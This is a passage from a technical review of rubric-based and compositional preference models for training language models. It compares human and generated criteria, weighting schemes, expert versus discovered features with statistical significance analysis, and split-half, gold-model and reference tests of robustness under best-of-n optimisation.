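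Both versions beat human rubrics alone on all nine measures. (The AlpacaEval score of 55.0 is attributed to comparisons with the original model in the paper's text, but to the other version in its table.) Criteria drawn from single responses did almost as well on the held-out rubrics but worse on the public tests, and the model ended up scoring lower on GPQA-Diamond than it had at the start. Comparing two answers to the same question also seemed to help when Calderon and colleagues searched for concepts.

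The added criteria are uneven in quality, even though the average result is better with them. For the chemical synthesis, a human criterion already required glyoxal as the starting material, and o3-mini added another with the same requirement, worth 4 points. o3-mini also added a criterion for a concise response, alongside others for cost analysis, purification and industrial scale-up.

### Tests on hard comparisons and in professional fields

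Zhang and colleagues tested rubrics as an aid to judging rather than as a training signal. They selected 1,147 difficult comparisons from existing datasets, including pairs in which the rejected response was at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one or had better formatting. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria from the prompt alone, and a senior reviewer combined their lists, usually into four to six criteria.

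Ordinary reward models and language-model judges chose correctly only about 40–50% of the time. Methods that generate their own rubrics reached about 58%, and Zhang and colleagues put the gap between generated and human rubrics at 27%. Using more computation on generated rubrics brought rapidly diminishing returns. The models could check explicit instructions but often missed requirements the user had not stated.

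A later result supports the size of the gap. Yang and colleagues achieved 77.1% accuracy using the benchmark's human rubrics with a newer grader and equal weights. However, the benchmark favours pairs with misleading appearances by design, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary prompts.

Physicians wrote weighted rubrics for the health conversations in HealthBench. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared generated rubrics with the physicians' and found that they captured some of the general intent but missed fine-grained, clinically grounded criteria. Showing the model a few examples helped modestly, and retrieving rubrics for similar questions helped more. These comparisons measure how similar the rubrics are, but two differently worded rubrics can still rank responses similarly. *Rubricon* (2026) has a more direct design for HealthBench, scoring the same responses with both kinds of rubric and correlating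 the rankings.

A result from law suggests that the rubric format itself can lose information. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric research, reports that rubric scores on a legal benchmark had a rank correlation of only 0.150 with response quality, compared with 0.908 for pairwise comparisons. Someone who compares two legal arguments can respond to differences that no criterion mentions.

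### Making generated rubrics more reliable

A language model can judge less accurately with a poor rubric than with none. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple generated rubrics reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of language-model judges, from 55.6% to 42.9%.

In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) examined how much rubric quality matters. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models as judges, then had the untrained versions write rubrics for difficult comparisons. GPT-5 rated each rubric, and they kept 300 comparisons that had at least one good and one bad rubric.

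| Judge | No rubric | Random rubric | Good rubric | Bad rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 50.3% | 48.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 62.4% | 74.7% | 49.3% |

GPT-5's ratings depended partly on whether a rubric distinguished the chosen response from the rejected one, so some of the difference comes from the rating method itself. The judges still clearly followed the rubrics, including those that led them to the wrong answer.

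**Contrasting good and bad responses.** In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a language model a prompt with its preferred and rejected responses and ask for a rubric of criteria that explain the preference. Some criteria are "hard rules", which restate explicit instructions, and others are "principles", which describe general qualities such as sound reasoning. The same model then judges the pair using the rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if the model's verdict disagrees with the preference label. They use the remaining examples to fine-tune one model to write rubrics and another to apply them. To judge a new pair, the first model writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and the second uses it to compare the responses.

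The table gives accuracy on three tests and the average over all ten tests in the main comparison. RM-R1 is a family of reward models that reason before judging.

| Model | RM-Bench, chat | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2, precise instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to write and apply rubrics | 63.9 | 60.8 | 8.1 | 57.7 |
| RM-R1-7B | 64.2 | 65.2 | 20.6 | 61.7 |
| Rubric-RM-8B | 65.7 | 67.0 | 34.4 | 70.1 |
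| Rubric-RM-8B, majority of five judgements | 67.0 | 67.5 | 40.0 | 73.0 |
| RM-R1-14B | 71.4 | 74.6 | 30.6 | 71.7 |

Liu and colleagues' Rubric-RM scores an average of 8.4 points higher than the best model of similar size. Much of the lead comes from tests of instruction following, where the prompt itself supplies many of the criteria. On HelpSteer3, which records overall human preferences, the lead is 1.8 points, and the larger RM-R1 model does much better.

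**Learning when to ignore a rubric.** Liu and colleagues' filter keeps a useless rubric if the judge would have been right without it. Kawabata and Sugawara instead generate 16 rubrics per comparison and record the probability that a model gives to the correct answer with and without each one. A rubric is helpful if it raises that probability to above 50%, and misleading if it lowers it to below 50%. If a model starts at 60%, a rubric that takes it to 80% is helpful and one that takes it to 30% is misleading. One that takes it to 55% is neither, although Liu and colleagues' filter would keep it.

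From each comparison, the method takes the most helpful rubric and the most misleading one. It trains the rubric generator to prefer the helpful rubric and the judge to tell the two apart. If the judge classifies a new rubric as misleading, it evaluates the comparison again without a rubric. Training requires only ordinary preference labels, and the experiments used 5,000.

The last column of the table gives the average for Tulu3-8B on the same four tests, and the others are for Qwen3-8B.

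| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | Average | Tulu3 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 89.1 | 80.1 | 69.7 | 60.9 | 75.0 | 45.3 |
| Trained judge, no rubric | 89.8 | 81.3 | 67.6 | 60.1 | 74.7 | 55.0 |
| Trained judge, own rubrics | 90.8 | 81.3 | 69.4 | 60.8 | 75.6 | 52.8 |
| C2 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 71.0 | 63.5 | 78.5 | 58.3 |
| Trained judge, rubrics from a 32B model | 91.3 | 84.6 | 73.9 | 63.9 | 78.4 | 70.4 |

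C2 improved both Qwen3-8B and the weaker Tulu3. With Qwen3-8B, it matched the results achieved with rubrics from a model four times larger, but with Tulu3 it remained 12 points behind. Training on preferences can teach a model to choose among rubrics it can already write, but is less likely to supply knowledge the model lacks. The C2 generator also takes both responses as input, so each rubric is specific to one comparison and can't serve as a common standard for many drafts.

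**Asking from several points of view.** In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use neither training nor preference labels. They ask a language model to write criteria five times, once each as a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. In each role, the model writes three to seven criteria with weights from 1 to 3. They then pool the criteria and remove exact duplicates.

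In one example, a user asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. A rubric written without roles gives its highest weight to listing all the companies, which no single response could do properly. The five-role rubric rewards admitting this and proposing a narrower scope.

The table shows accuracy when GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, both writes and applies the rubrics. Chasing the Tail is an earlier method that refines rubrics by comparing strong responses.

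| Rubric generation | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 52.3 | 56.5 | 43.3 |
| One prompt, with a sample response | 64.4 | 67.8 | 52.8 |
| Chasing the Tail | 61.3 | 64.0 | 54.4 |
| Five roles | 74.5 | 74.8 | 57.8 |

Having more criteria could explain some of this gain. Scores built from a few yes-or-no answers often tie, and a tie counts as an error on RewardBench 2. Fu and colleagues tested this by running the single-role prompt five times with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, and pooling the results. The pooled results scored 43.9% on RewardBench 2, compared with 51.2% for the five roles, so different viewpoints seem to help beyond the effect of repetition. The list of roles is fixed, though, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a coding task and a moral question may need different roles.

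Training the 3-billion-parameter model with the rubrics on 2,000 general prompts raised its score on a difficult part of HealthBench from 25.6 to 32.1, compared with 28.7 for the best alternative. Generated rubrics can therefore move a model towards what physicians reward, even if they miss many of the physicians' criteria.

### Deciding how much each criterion counts

Yang and colleagues propose weighting criteria by their importance to the prompt rather than equally. For each pair of criteria, they ask a language model which is more important, in both orders, and treat the two as equal if the answers disagree.

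The answers go into a table in which the entry for criteria i and j is a fixed number α if i is more important, 1/α if j is, and 1 if they are equal. The weights are the table's principal eigenvector, a set of positive numbers whose ratios approximate the entries, and match them exactly if the answers are fully consistent. If the answers conflict too much, for example because A ranks above B, B above C and C above A, the model reviews them once.

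In a simplified version of the case about the capital of France, the rubric has three criteria: the correct city, a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, a wrong answer with both decorations scores 2/3 and a plain correct answer scores 1/3. If correctness is more important than either of the other two criteria, which are equally important, and α is 3, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the correct answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4. With α at 2, the two answers would tie.

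Yang and colleagues compared weighting methods using the same criteria and the same grader's verdicts. One method, "correlation-based" weighting, reduces the weight of criteria that tend to be met together.

| Test | Equal weights | Weights assigned directly | Correlation-based | Pairwise importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
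| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 74.4% | 76.2% |

The new weights beat equal weights on every test, by 1.3 to 4.2 points. The researchers chose α and the threshold for reviewing answers separately for each benchmark, which may have increased the lead, but the method's average stayed ahead of the correlation-based one at every α they tried from 2 upwards. On RubricBench, better weights improve results much less than replacing generated criteria with human ones would, so having the right criteria appears to matter more than weighting them precisely. The number of queries also grows quickly with the number of criteria, reaching 306 for a rubric with 18.

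Assigned weights differ in meaning from the coefficients of a compositional preference model. A fitted coefficient can show that people ignored something important, as with the zero weight for factual accuracy in Calderon and colleagues' model. A language model asked about importance would almost certainly have put accuracy near the top. Assigning weights this way protects a rubric from some of the annotators' bad habits, but the weights may not match what people want, and nothing in the procedure would reveal the mismatch. Chen and colleagues describe a study that compared rubric scores with business conversion rates and found that some criteria predicted conversion well while others were almost unrelated to it. Yang and colleagues add that a language model may not know enough to rank criteria in fields such as healthcare.

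### Whether every fixed list must miss something

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for prompt-specific criteria. They state that for any finite fixed set of criteria, some possible true reward has no correlation with the rubric's score, and that better design cannot overcome this. The result comes from *CARMO* (2024), which proposes generating criteria for each prompt. Its theorem says that for any criteria c₁, ..., cₙ there is a reward R such that

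correlation(α₁c₁ + ... + αₙcₙ + β, R) = 0

for every choice of the coefficients α and the constant β. The best prediction of R from a weighted sum of the criteria is then no better than always guessing R's average.

The proof is geometric. After subtracting its average, each criterion can be treated as a vector with one entry for each possible case, and two such vectors are uncorrelated if they are at right angles. Weighted sums of n criteria fill at most n dimensions. If there are more than n + 1 possible cases, there is a direction at right angles to all of these sums, and the criteria miss a reward that varies only in that direction.

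For example, suppose the reward is 1 for a detailed medical answer or a brief joke, and 0 for a brief medical answer or a detailed joke, and that all four are equally common. Detailed and brief responses then both have an average reward of 0.5, so the best coefficient for detail is zero. Adding a criterion for whether the prompt is medical doesn't help, because the average is also 0.5 for both kinds of prompt. Yet the two criteria together determine the reward exactly. The theorem covers only weighted sums, and a model that let the coefficient for detail depend on the prompt would make no errors here.

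The theorem also doesn't establish how likely such a reward is. Its proof constructs one reward that a given list fails to match, and people's actual preferences may be nothing like that reward. Chen and colleagues therefore go further than their source when they write that the probability of a fixed rubric matching the true reward approaches zero as tasks become more diverse.

Prompt-specific rubrics solve the example, since one rubric can reward detail and another brevity, but the theorem still applies to them. The rubric for any one prompt is still a finite list. The theorem also applies to the system as a whole, because once its rubric generator and grader are fixed, it gives one score to each combination of prompt and response. That score can be treated as a single criterion, and some reward will be uncorrelated with it. The same is true of a standard preference model with billions of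 parameters, so the theorem is not a reason to choose one design over another.

A result from Rezaei and colleagues is more useful because it depends on how much a rubric leaves out. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, and that the rubric contains only some of these but weights them correctly. The error in each training update is then at most the total size of the missing weights, multiplied by a factor that depends on the model being trained, so the harm that leaving out a criterion can do grows with its weight. In their experiments, adding the same general criteria to every human rubric lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 46.4% to 44.4% but raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 52.4% to 53.8%. Adding criteria drawn from comparing responses to the particular prompt raised both, which suggests that much of the missing weight was specific to the prompt.

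## Comparing the accuracy of expert-crafted and discovered features

Human-written criteria did better than generated ones in most tests of prompt-specific rubrics. For fixed lists of features, the main direct comparison is by Bravansky and colleagues, who tested their discovered features against the 14 that Go and colleagues chose by hand. The two kinds of list predicted human choices about equally well, but the test has too many gaps to show which method is better.

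### The head-to-head test

For each dataset, Bravansky and colleagues fitted one preference model to the expert features and three to the discovered features, using the first 5, the first 14 and all 50 that their search selected. They measured pairwise accuracy and win rates, with Flan-T5-Large writing the responses and GPT-4 Turbo judging them.

| Features | HH-RLHF accuracy | HH-RLHF win rate | SHP accuracy | SHP win rate |
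|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 expert-crafted | 68.9% | 81% | 65.9% | 56.2% |
| First 5 discovered | 63.6% | 83% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| First 14 discovered | 65.5% | 82% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| All 50 discovered | 68.1% | 80% | 67.9% | 55% |

With 14 features each, the expert list was 3.4 points more accurate than the discovered list on HH-RLHF and about as accurate on SHP. Increasing the discovered features from 14 to 50 added 2.6 points on HH-RLHF and 2.1 on SHP. The discovered list was then 0.8 points less accurate than the 14 expert features on HH-RLHF and 2.0 points more accurate on SHP. Averaged over the two datasets, the 50 discovered features reached 68.0% and the 14 expert features 67.4%.

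In their abstract, Bravansky and colleagues call the accuracy of discovered features "comparable" to that of expert-crafted features, which fits these figures. But they end their evaluation by claiming "superior accuracy", which is true of only one of the six comparisons, the one with 50 features on SHP. They also claim superior win rates, which is true of four of the six. The two exceptions are the 50-feature models, which were the most accurate discovered models. No discovered list beat the expert features on both accuracy and win rate on the same dataset.

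Bravansky and colleagues acknowledge that adding features did not clearly improve win rates. On HH-RLHF the win rate fell from 83% to 80% as the list grew, and on SHP it fell by 13.5 points between 14 features and 50. Chance could explain much of this. If they used 100 prompts, as Go and colleagues did, each win rate has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so the differences on HH-RLHF mean little and the drop on SHP is about two standard errors of the difference. The drop on SHP may also have occurred because the models were trained on replies by Reddit users but then chose among drafts by a small language model. Features that distinguish good human replies from mediocre ones may not distinguish between those drafts.

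The expert features' win rate of 56.2% on SHP is surprisingly low. The same features achieved 67.2% in the original experiment, which used GPT-3.5 as the scorer and Claude 2 as the judge. Against that figure, the 14 discovered features would lead by 1.3 points instead of 12.3. The two experiments used different scorers and judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the 11-point difference makes this baseline a weak basis for claiming that the discovered features have a better win rate.

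The contents of the lists may explain why the expert-crafted features did better on HH-RLHF but not on SHP. The HH-RLHF annotators judged helpfulness and honesty, and only the expert list directly covers helpfulness and factual correctness. SHP is based on the votes of Reddit users, who vote for whatever they like. Among the discovered features for SHP, "conveys surprise or unexpectedness" had the largest coefficient (0.217) and "employs a playful and whimsical tone" had the fourth largest (0.159), while the expert list has no features about tone.

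### How large a difference the test could detect

The results table has no error bars, and Bravansky and colleagues don't give the number of test pairs in describing the experiment. The size matters because the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n pairs is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

An accuracy of 68% measured on 2,000 pairs has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. If two models were each tested on their own 2,000 pairs, the difference between their accuracies would have a standard error of about 1.5 points and would need to reach 2.9 points to be significant at the 5% level. By that standard, the 3.4-point deficit on HH-RLHF is probably real, while the 2.0-point lead on SHP could be chance.

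A better test uses the fact that both models are evaluated on the same pairs. In an invented example with 2,000 pairs, model A is right on 1,360 (68%) and model B on 1,320 (66%).

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 1,140 | 220 |
| A wrong | 180 | 460 |

The models can be compared only on the 400 pairs that one got right and the other got wrong, not on the 1,140 that both got right or the 460 that both got wrong. Equally good models would tend to split the 400 evenly, but A got 220 right and B got 180. A's lead of 40 pairs has a standard error of √400 = 20, so it is two standard errors, just enough to be significant. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of about 30 pairs, and the same lead would not be significant. The paired test is more sensitive because it removes variation that the models share. For example, both models will usually count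 as wrong when an annotator picked the plainly worse response.

The next table shows the results of these calculations for several test sizes. The last column is for the case where exactly one model is right on 20% of the pairs, as in the example.

| Test pairs | Standard error of one accuracy | Smallest significant gap, separate test sets | Smallest significant gap, paired test |
|---|---|---|---|
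| 500 | 2.1 points | 5.8 points | 3.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 4.1 points | 2.8 points |
| 2,000 | 1.0 points | 2.9 points | 2.0 points |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 1.8 points | 1.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 1.3 points | 0.9 points |

On these assumptions, the 50 discovered features' lead on SHP would need about 2,000 pairs to be significant in a paired test, and their 0.8-point deficit on HH-RLHF would need about 12,000. Readers cannot run the paired test from the published accuracies, which don't show how often the models disagreed.

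A larger test set would measure the accuracy of these particular lists more precisely, but it would show little about how well either method works in general. The discovery procedure samples responses and candidate features at random, so a second run would produce a different list with a different accuracy. A second team of experts would also produce a different list with a different accuracy. Bravansky and colleagues used a single discovered list for each dataset, and they acknowledge that the randomness in their method may call for repeated runs.

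### Where the conditions differed

The expert baseline in the table comes from a new experiment. Go and colleagues published win rates and comparisons with other preference models, but no accuracy on held-out human labels. Rerunning their features was the right choice, because a newer scorer would otherwise have given the discovered features an unfair advantage. Bravansky and colleagues imply, but don't state, that the same model scored both lists. In their version of the expert list, one scale is reversed, so a reply gets a 10 for ignoring the user's individual preferences. Regression can correct for this by reversing the sign of the coefficient, so the effect on accuracy should be small.

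Comparing 50 discovered features with 14 expert-crafted ones favours the discovered set because it is larger, and experts could also have written 50. Go and colleagues found no gain in win rate beyond six features, but they stopped at 14, so their result doesn't show how much another 36 would have added. The 50-feature models may also use fewer than 50 features, because the researchers excluded those whose ratings varied little.

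The comparison at 14 features, however, may be unfair to the discovered features. The search ranked them without using the preference labels, whereas the experts chose features they expected to influence preferences. Using a regression on the training pairs to pick the 14 most useful of the 50 discovered features might have closed some of the 3.4-point gap on HH-RLHF, and would have required only labels that the fitting step already uses.

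The lists also measure length differently. The original expert list includes an exact token count, whereas the discovered lists rely on a scorer's impression of whether a response "is longer and more detailed". On SHP, that feature had the third-largest coefficient, and "provides minimal detail and context" had the second largest, with a negative sign. Much of the discovered list's accuracy on SHP may therefore come from length. Neither group reports how well length alone predicts the labels.

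The table also lacks a standard preference model, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a developer loses by using named features of either kind. Results from other studies differ. The sparse-autoencoder features of Movva and colleagues predicted preferences much less accurately than a fine-tuned model on HH-RLHF, while the concepts of Calderon and colleagues matched a fine-tuned model's accuracy on the eight domains in their study.

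### Evidence from other studies

Go and colleagues cite two other papers from 2023 as evidence that a linear combination of features can predict human judgements accurately: *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, and *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo. Both groups fitted regressions to hand-written features. Their work supports using a weighted sum as a preference model, but it can't show whether discovered features would have been more accurate.

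*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) used both engineers and a language model to develop criteria for how developers choose between two pieces of machine-written code. It covered autocompletion, chat and instruction-based edits, with about 500 comparisons in each setting. In each setting, three engineers reviewed 30 comparisons and explained which response they preferred and why, while GPT-4o described the differences between the responses in 90. A language model then merged the results into ten criteria per setting.

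GPT-5.1 marked which response better satisfied each criterion. The researchers then fitted separate logistic regressions to the developers' choices and to the choices of each of 13 automated judges. They had merged the engineers' criteria with GPT-4o's before fitting, so they report no separate accuracy for either group. The published lists mark each criterion's source, so a follow-up could fit the two groups separately. That comparison would still be imperfect because a language model turned the engineers' remarks into criteria.

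Mittal and colleagues grouped the criteria into 16 themes, 11 of which match established measures of software quality, such as error handling and conciseness. This is weak evidence that a list produced by engineers and GPT-4o together covers established measures. Because the engineers helped to produce the list, the overlap doesn't show that GPT-4o would have found those themes without them.

The study is more useful for interpreting win rates. In chat, automated judges gave more weight to explanations of the code than developers did, and the gap was significant for some judges, including GPT-4o. The GPT-4 Turbo judge in the head-to-head test may also have had preferences that differ from people's. If so, a feature list could get a higher win rate by matching the judge's preferences.

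The results for individual judges call for some caution. With 13 judges and 30 criteria, there are 390 possible differences. About 20 would pass a 95% test by chance, and Mittal and colleagues found 35. Their test also treats the developers' coefficients as exact, though they are estimates from about 500 pairs. Pooling the judges gives a firmer result, with significant differences on eight criteria, including the one for explanations.

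**Designed features added to existing models.** *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports much larger effects from hand-designed features. The researchers trained ten existing language models on HH-RLHF and added four features: response length, a toxicity score, a refusal indicator, and the similarity in meaning between prompt and response. Pairwise accuracy rose by 7 to 11 percentage points in every model. The best model was a reward model that other developers had already trained on HH-RLHF, and the table shows how each feature affected it.

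| Input | Pairwise accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 72% | – |
| Text and refusal | 74% | 2 points |
| Text and length | 75% | 3 points |
| Text and similarity | 77% | 5 points |
| Text and toxicity | 78% | 6 points |
| Text and all four | 83% | 11 points |

The test set has 8,550 pairs, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about half a point, so chance variation in the test sample cannot explain gains of this size. But the gains are hard to reconcile with what Oprea and Bâra found in the data. Preferred and rejected responses had nearly the same refusal rate (72–73%), average length (956 and 940 characters) and similarity to the prompt. The refusal rate is implausible for a dataset in which most comparisons concern helpfulness, so the refusal indicator was probably detecting something else as well. Also, a model that takes the text as input already has information about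 a response's length and whether it is a refusal.

In Oprea and Bâra's figures, the separate gains from the four features add up to 16 points but the combined gain is 11, so the features seem to overlap more than they reinforce one another. Oprea and Bâra suggest that features with little effect alone become informative in combination, but there is no sign of that among these four.

The features may still interact with the text. The augmented model multiplies each feature by the numbers in its representation of the text, which adds many trainable weights. Some of the improvement may come from those extra weights. Replacing the four features with random numbers would test this, but the paper reports neither this control nor repeated runs.

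Even if the gains hold up, they aren't direct evidence about whether experts or automated methods should write the features. The study includes no discovered features for comparison, and its four designed features supplement a black-box model instead of replacing it.

### A procedure for a fair comparison

To find out whether experts or an automatic procedure write better features, researchers would need to keep everything else the same. A suitable experiment could follow these steps:

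1. Divide the comparisons into sets for discovery, fitting and testing, and give both sides the same sets. Keep all comparisons that share a prompt in one set, so that no test response also appears in the discovery data.
2. Collect several lists of each kind. Five teams of experts could each write a list after reading the discovery set, and the automatic procedure could run on it five times. Include lists that a language model writes in response to a single request, since a complicated procedure should beat that. When Bravansky and colleagues used 50 features to predict the categories of newspaper articles, a list from a single request was 13.4 points less accurate than one from their full procedure. On encyclopedia entries the two were level at over 99%. They report no such comparison for preferences.
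3. Compare lists of equal size, for example with 5, 14 and 50 features, and count only those that enter the model. Use the same rule to shorten every list.
4. Have one scorer rate all the features, with the same prompt format and the same number of features per query.
5. Fit every list with the same regression and the same way of choosing the regularisation. Randomise which response comes first. In their autocompletion data, Mittal and colleagues kept only cases in which the developer had accepted the second suggestion, so position alone would predict every label.
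6. Fit three reference models to the same pairs: one that uses only the difference in length, one that uses only a rating for helpfulness, and a standard preference model. Then add the exact length to every list and check whether the gap between experts and the automatic procedure remains.
7. Fit an expert list and a discovered list together. If the combination is more accurate than a list of the same size from either source, each contains information that the other lacks, even if the two tie when tested separately.
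8. Report the difference in accuracy from a paired test, with a confidence interval that reflects variation between prompts and between lists. If two models disagree on 20% of pairs, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference requires about 3,900 test pairs, and a 1-point difference requires about 15,700. Rating 3,900 pairs on one expert list of 14 and one discovered list of 50 takes about 100,000 queries at five features each.
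9. For win rates, let every preference model choose from the same drafts, and have people judge at least a sample of the choices.

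## Testing whether the scores hold up under optimisation and on new data

A preference model can predict held-out choices well and still fail when someone searches for the responses it scores highest. In 2023, Go and colleagues used three tests for this problem. The split-half test compares two versions of a model fitted to separate halves of the data. The gold-model test replaces people's labels with another model's and treats that model's score as the truth. The reference test compares a model with one trained on far more data. In 2025, Bravansky and colleagues repeated the split-half and reference tests on discovered features.

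All three tests rely on best-of-n sampling. Go and colleagues had Flan-T5-Large generate 256 responses to each of 100 held-out prompts. They standardised every preference model's scores, so a gap of 1 between two models' scores is one standard deviation.

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling follows from a short calculation. Rank all possible responses by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. An ordinary response is equally likely to have any rank u, while the best of n responses has rank u with density n × u^(n−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the selected responses. For these responses log u averages −1/n, so

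KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

Increasing n from 16 to 256 raises the divergence only from about 1.8 to 4.5. A divergence of 10 would take about 60,000 responses per prompt. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so a preference model that holds up at n = 256 may still fail as a training reward.

### The split-half test

The test has five steps:

1. Divide the training pairs into two sets that share nothing. Go and colleagues put 10,000 pairs in each.
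2. Fit model A to one set and model B to the other, using the same method.
3. For each prompt, draw n responses and keep the one that A scores highest.
4. Record both models' scores for that response and average the difference over all prompts.
5. Repeat with larger values of n.

Each model's score reflects both a pattern shared by the two halves of the data and errors specific to its own half. The response that A scores highest is likely to be one that A overrates, and B's separate errors are no more likely to raise its score for that response than for any other. If the scores follow a normal distribution, B's average score for the selected responses equals A's multiplied by the correlation between the two models. The highest of 16 standardised scores averages 1.77, and the highest of 256 averages 2.83. The gap between A's and B's averages therefore grows from 0.18 to 0.28 if the correlation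 is 0.9, and from 0.88 to 1.41 if it is 0.5.

Go and colleagues found a much smaller gap for compositional preference models (CPMs) than for standard models. The gap remained much smaller up to n = 256 for the CPM with the Flan-T5 scorer. They tested the GPT-3.5 version only up to n = 16 because of the computation required. They also varied the number of training pairs from 100 to 10,000. The two CPMs agreed consistently once each had about 500 pairs, while the standard models agreed poorly, especially with little data.

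### The gold-model test

This test follows Gao, Schulman and Hilton's setup, in which researchers train a proxy model on a gold model's labels, select the response with the highest proxy score out of n, and check whether the average gold score keeps rising as n increases. Go and colleagues used the two externally trained reference models from their win-rate experiment as gold models, one for each dataset. The table gives the rank correlation between the average proxy score and the average gold score across values of n.

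| Proxy | HH-RLHF | SHP | Largest n |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPM, GPT-3.5 scorer | 0.997 | 0.981 | 16 |
| CPM, Flan-T5 scorer | 0.926 | 0.928 | 256 |
| Standard model | 0.665 | 0.057 | 256 |

The proxy's average score always rises with n, because adding responses to a batch can't lower its maximum. The rank correlation therefore depends only on how consistently the gold score rises. Suppose the gold score averages 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 at five increasing values of n. The drop at the end lowers the correlation to 0.7. A gold score that rose steadily from 0 to 0.04 would give a correlation of 1, even though selection had barely improved the responses.

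The CPM with the Flan-T5 scorer can be compared with the standard model because both use the same base model and the same range of n. On SHP, increasing n had no consistent effect on the gold score with the standard model but usually raised it with the CPM. The GPT-3.5 version's near-perfect correlations are less impressive because the test stopped at a divergence of 1.8, before overoptimisation was likely to appear.

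The CPMs were less prone to overoptimisation but not immune, as the gap between their proxy scores and the gold scores also grew with n, though it was smaller and opened later. The gold models have flaws too, so the test measures how well a proxy tracks another preference model, which may differ from how well it tracks human preferences.

### The reference test

The reference test uses the same two externally trained models but leaves the human labels in place. The reference model selects the best of n responses, and researchers compare its scores for the selected responses with the scores from the models under test. Go and colleagues expected the scores of a model that generalises well to stay close to the reference model's. Every model's scores rose along with the reference model's, and the CPMs' scores stayed closer to the reference scores than the standard model's did. Agreement with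 the reference, like the win rate, improved steadily with the size of the Flan-T5 scorer.

Because the reference model selects the responses, this test is unlikely to include ones that only the tested model overrates. It is therefore better evidence that a model recognises good responses than that it can resist exploitation.

### Why few coefficients give stable scores

Go and colleagues attribute the CPM's stability to its having only 14 coefficients. The standard error of a logistic regression coefficient shows how this works. For features that are uncorrelated with one another, it is approximately

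standard error = 1 / √(N × p(1 − p) × Var(d))

where N is the number of pairs, p is the probability that the first response wins, and d is the difference between the two responses on the feature. When choices are nearly even, p(1 − p) is about 0.25. A standardised feature has a variance of 1, so the difference between two unrelated responses has a variance of 2. The standard error is then √(2/N), which is 0.014 for 10,000 pairs and 0.063 for 500.

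In the GPT-3.5 version fitted to HH-RLHF, helpfulness has a coefficient of 0.246, which would still be about four standard errors from zero with 500 pairs. Ten of the 14 coefficients would be within two standard errors of zero, but these ten are small and affect the total less.

The errors in k coefficients add a variance of about 2k/N to a typical response's score. If the features were uncorrelated, the published coefficients would give the scores themselves a variance of about 0.23. The expected correlation between the scores from models fitted to two halves of the data is then 0.23/(0.23 + 2k/N).

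| Pairs in each half | 5 coefficients | 14 coefficients | 50 coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 500 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | over 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

These figures assume that extra features add no useful information, and they ignore regularisation, which makes a fitted model steadier. They still match the finding that CPMs became consistent at around 500 pairs. With 10,000 pairs, even 50 coefficients cause little disagreement. A standard model has billions of parameters, so training it on each half of the data can produce quite different scores.

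A preference model's scores can be stable even when its coefficients are not. If two features nearly always agree, fitting the model on one half of the data may produce coefficients of 0.3 and 0, while fitting it on the other half produces 0.1 and 0.2. The total score hardly changes, but anyone reading the coefficients would reach different conclusions about what people prefer.

### How discovered features did

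On HH-RLHF, Bravansky and colleagues found that discovered features were about as robust as expert-crafted ones in the split-half test. The gap between the two halves appeared only at high values of n. On SHP, the gap appeared with as few as four responses. Discovered features were clearly more robust than expert-crafted ones there, regardless of how many features the models used, and the model with five features did best. Bravansky and colleagues suggest that SHP preferences vary so much that models with more features fit noise.

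The advantage of five features agrees with the calculation above, but the calculation doesn't explain why 50 discovered features were more robust than 14 expert-crafted ones. The discovered features may have carried more information about what Reddit users like, or regularisation may have removed many of the 50. The difference could also be due to chance. The published confidence intervals come from resampling the prompts 500 times, so they don't include the variation from dividing the training data differently.

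In the reference test, models built from the two kinds of features diverged from the reference model by similar amounts. Adding more discovered features brought the model closer to the reference on HH-RLHF. On SHP, every model remained far from the reference, and Bravansky and colleagues suspect that SHP is a poor dataset to generalise from. Their closing claim of "superior" generalisability goes beyond these results. They didn't run the gold-model test, so there is no direct evidence on whether models built from discovered features resist overoptimisation as well as those built from expert-crafted ones.

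### What the split-half test cannot detect

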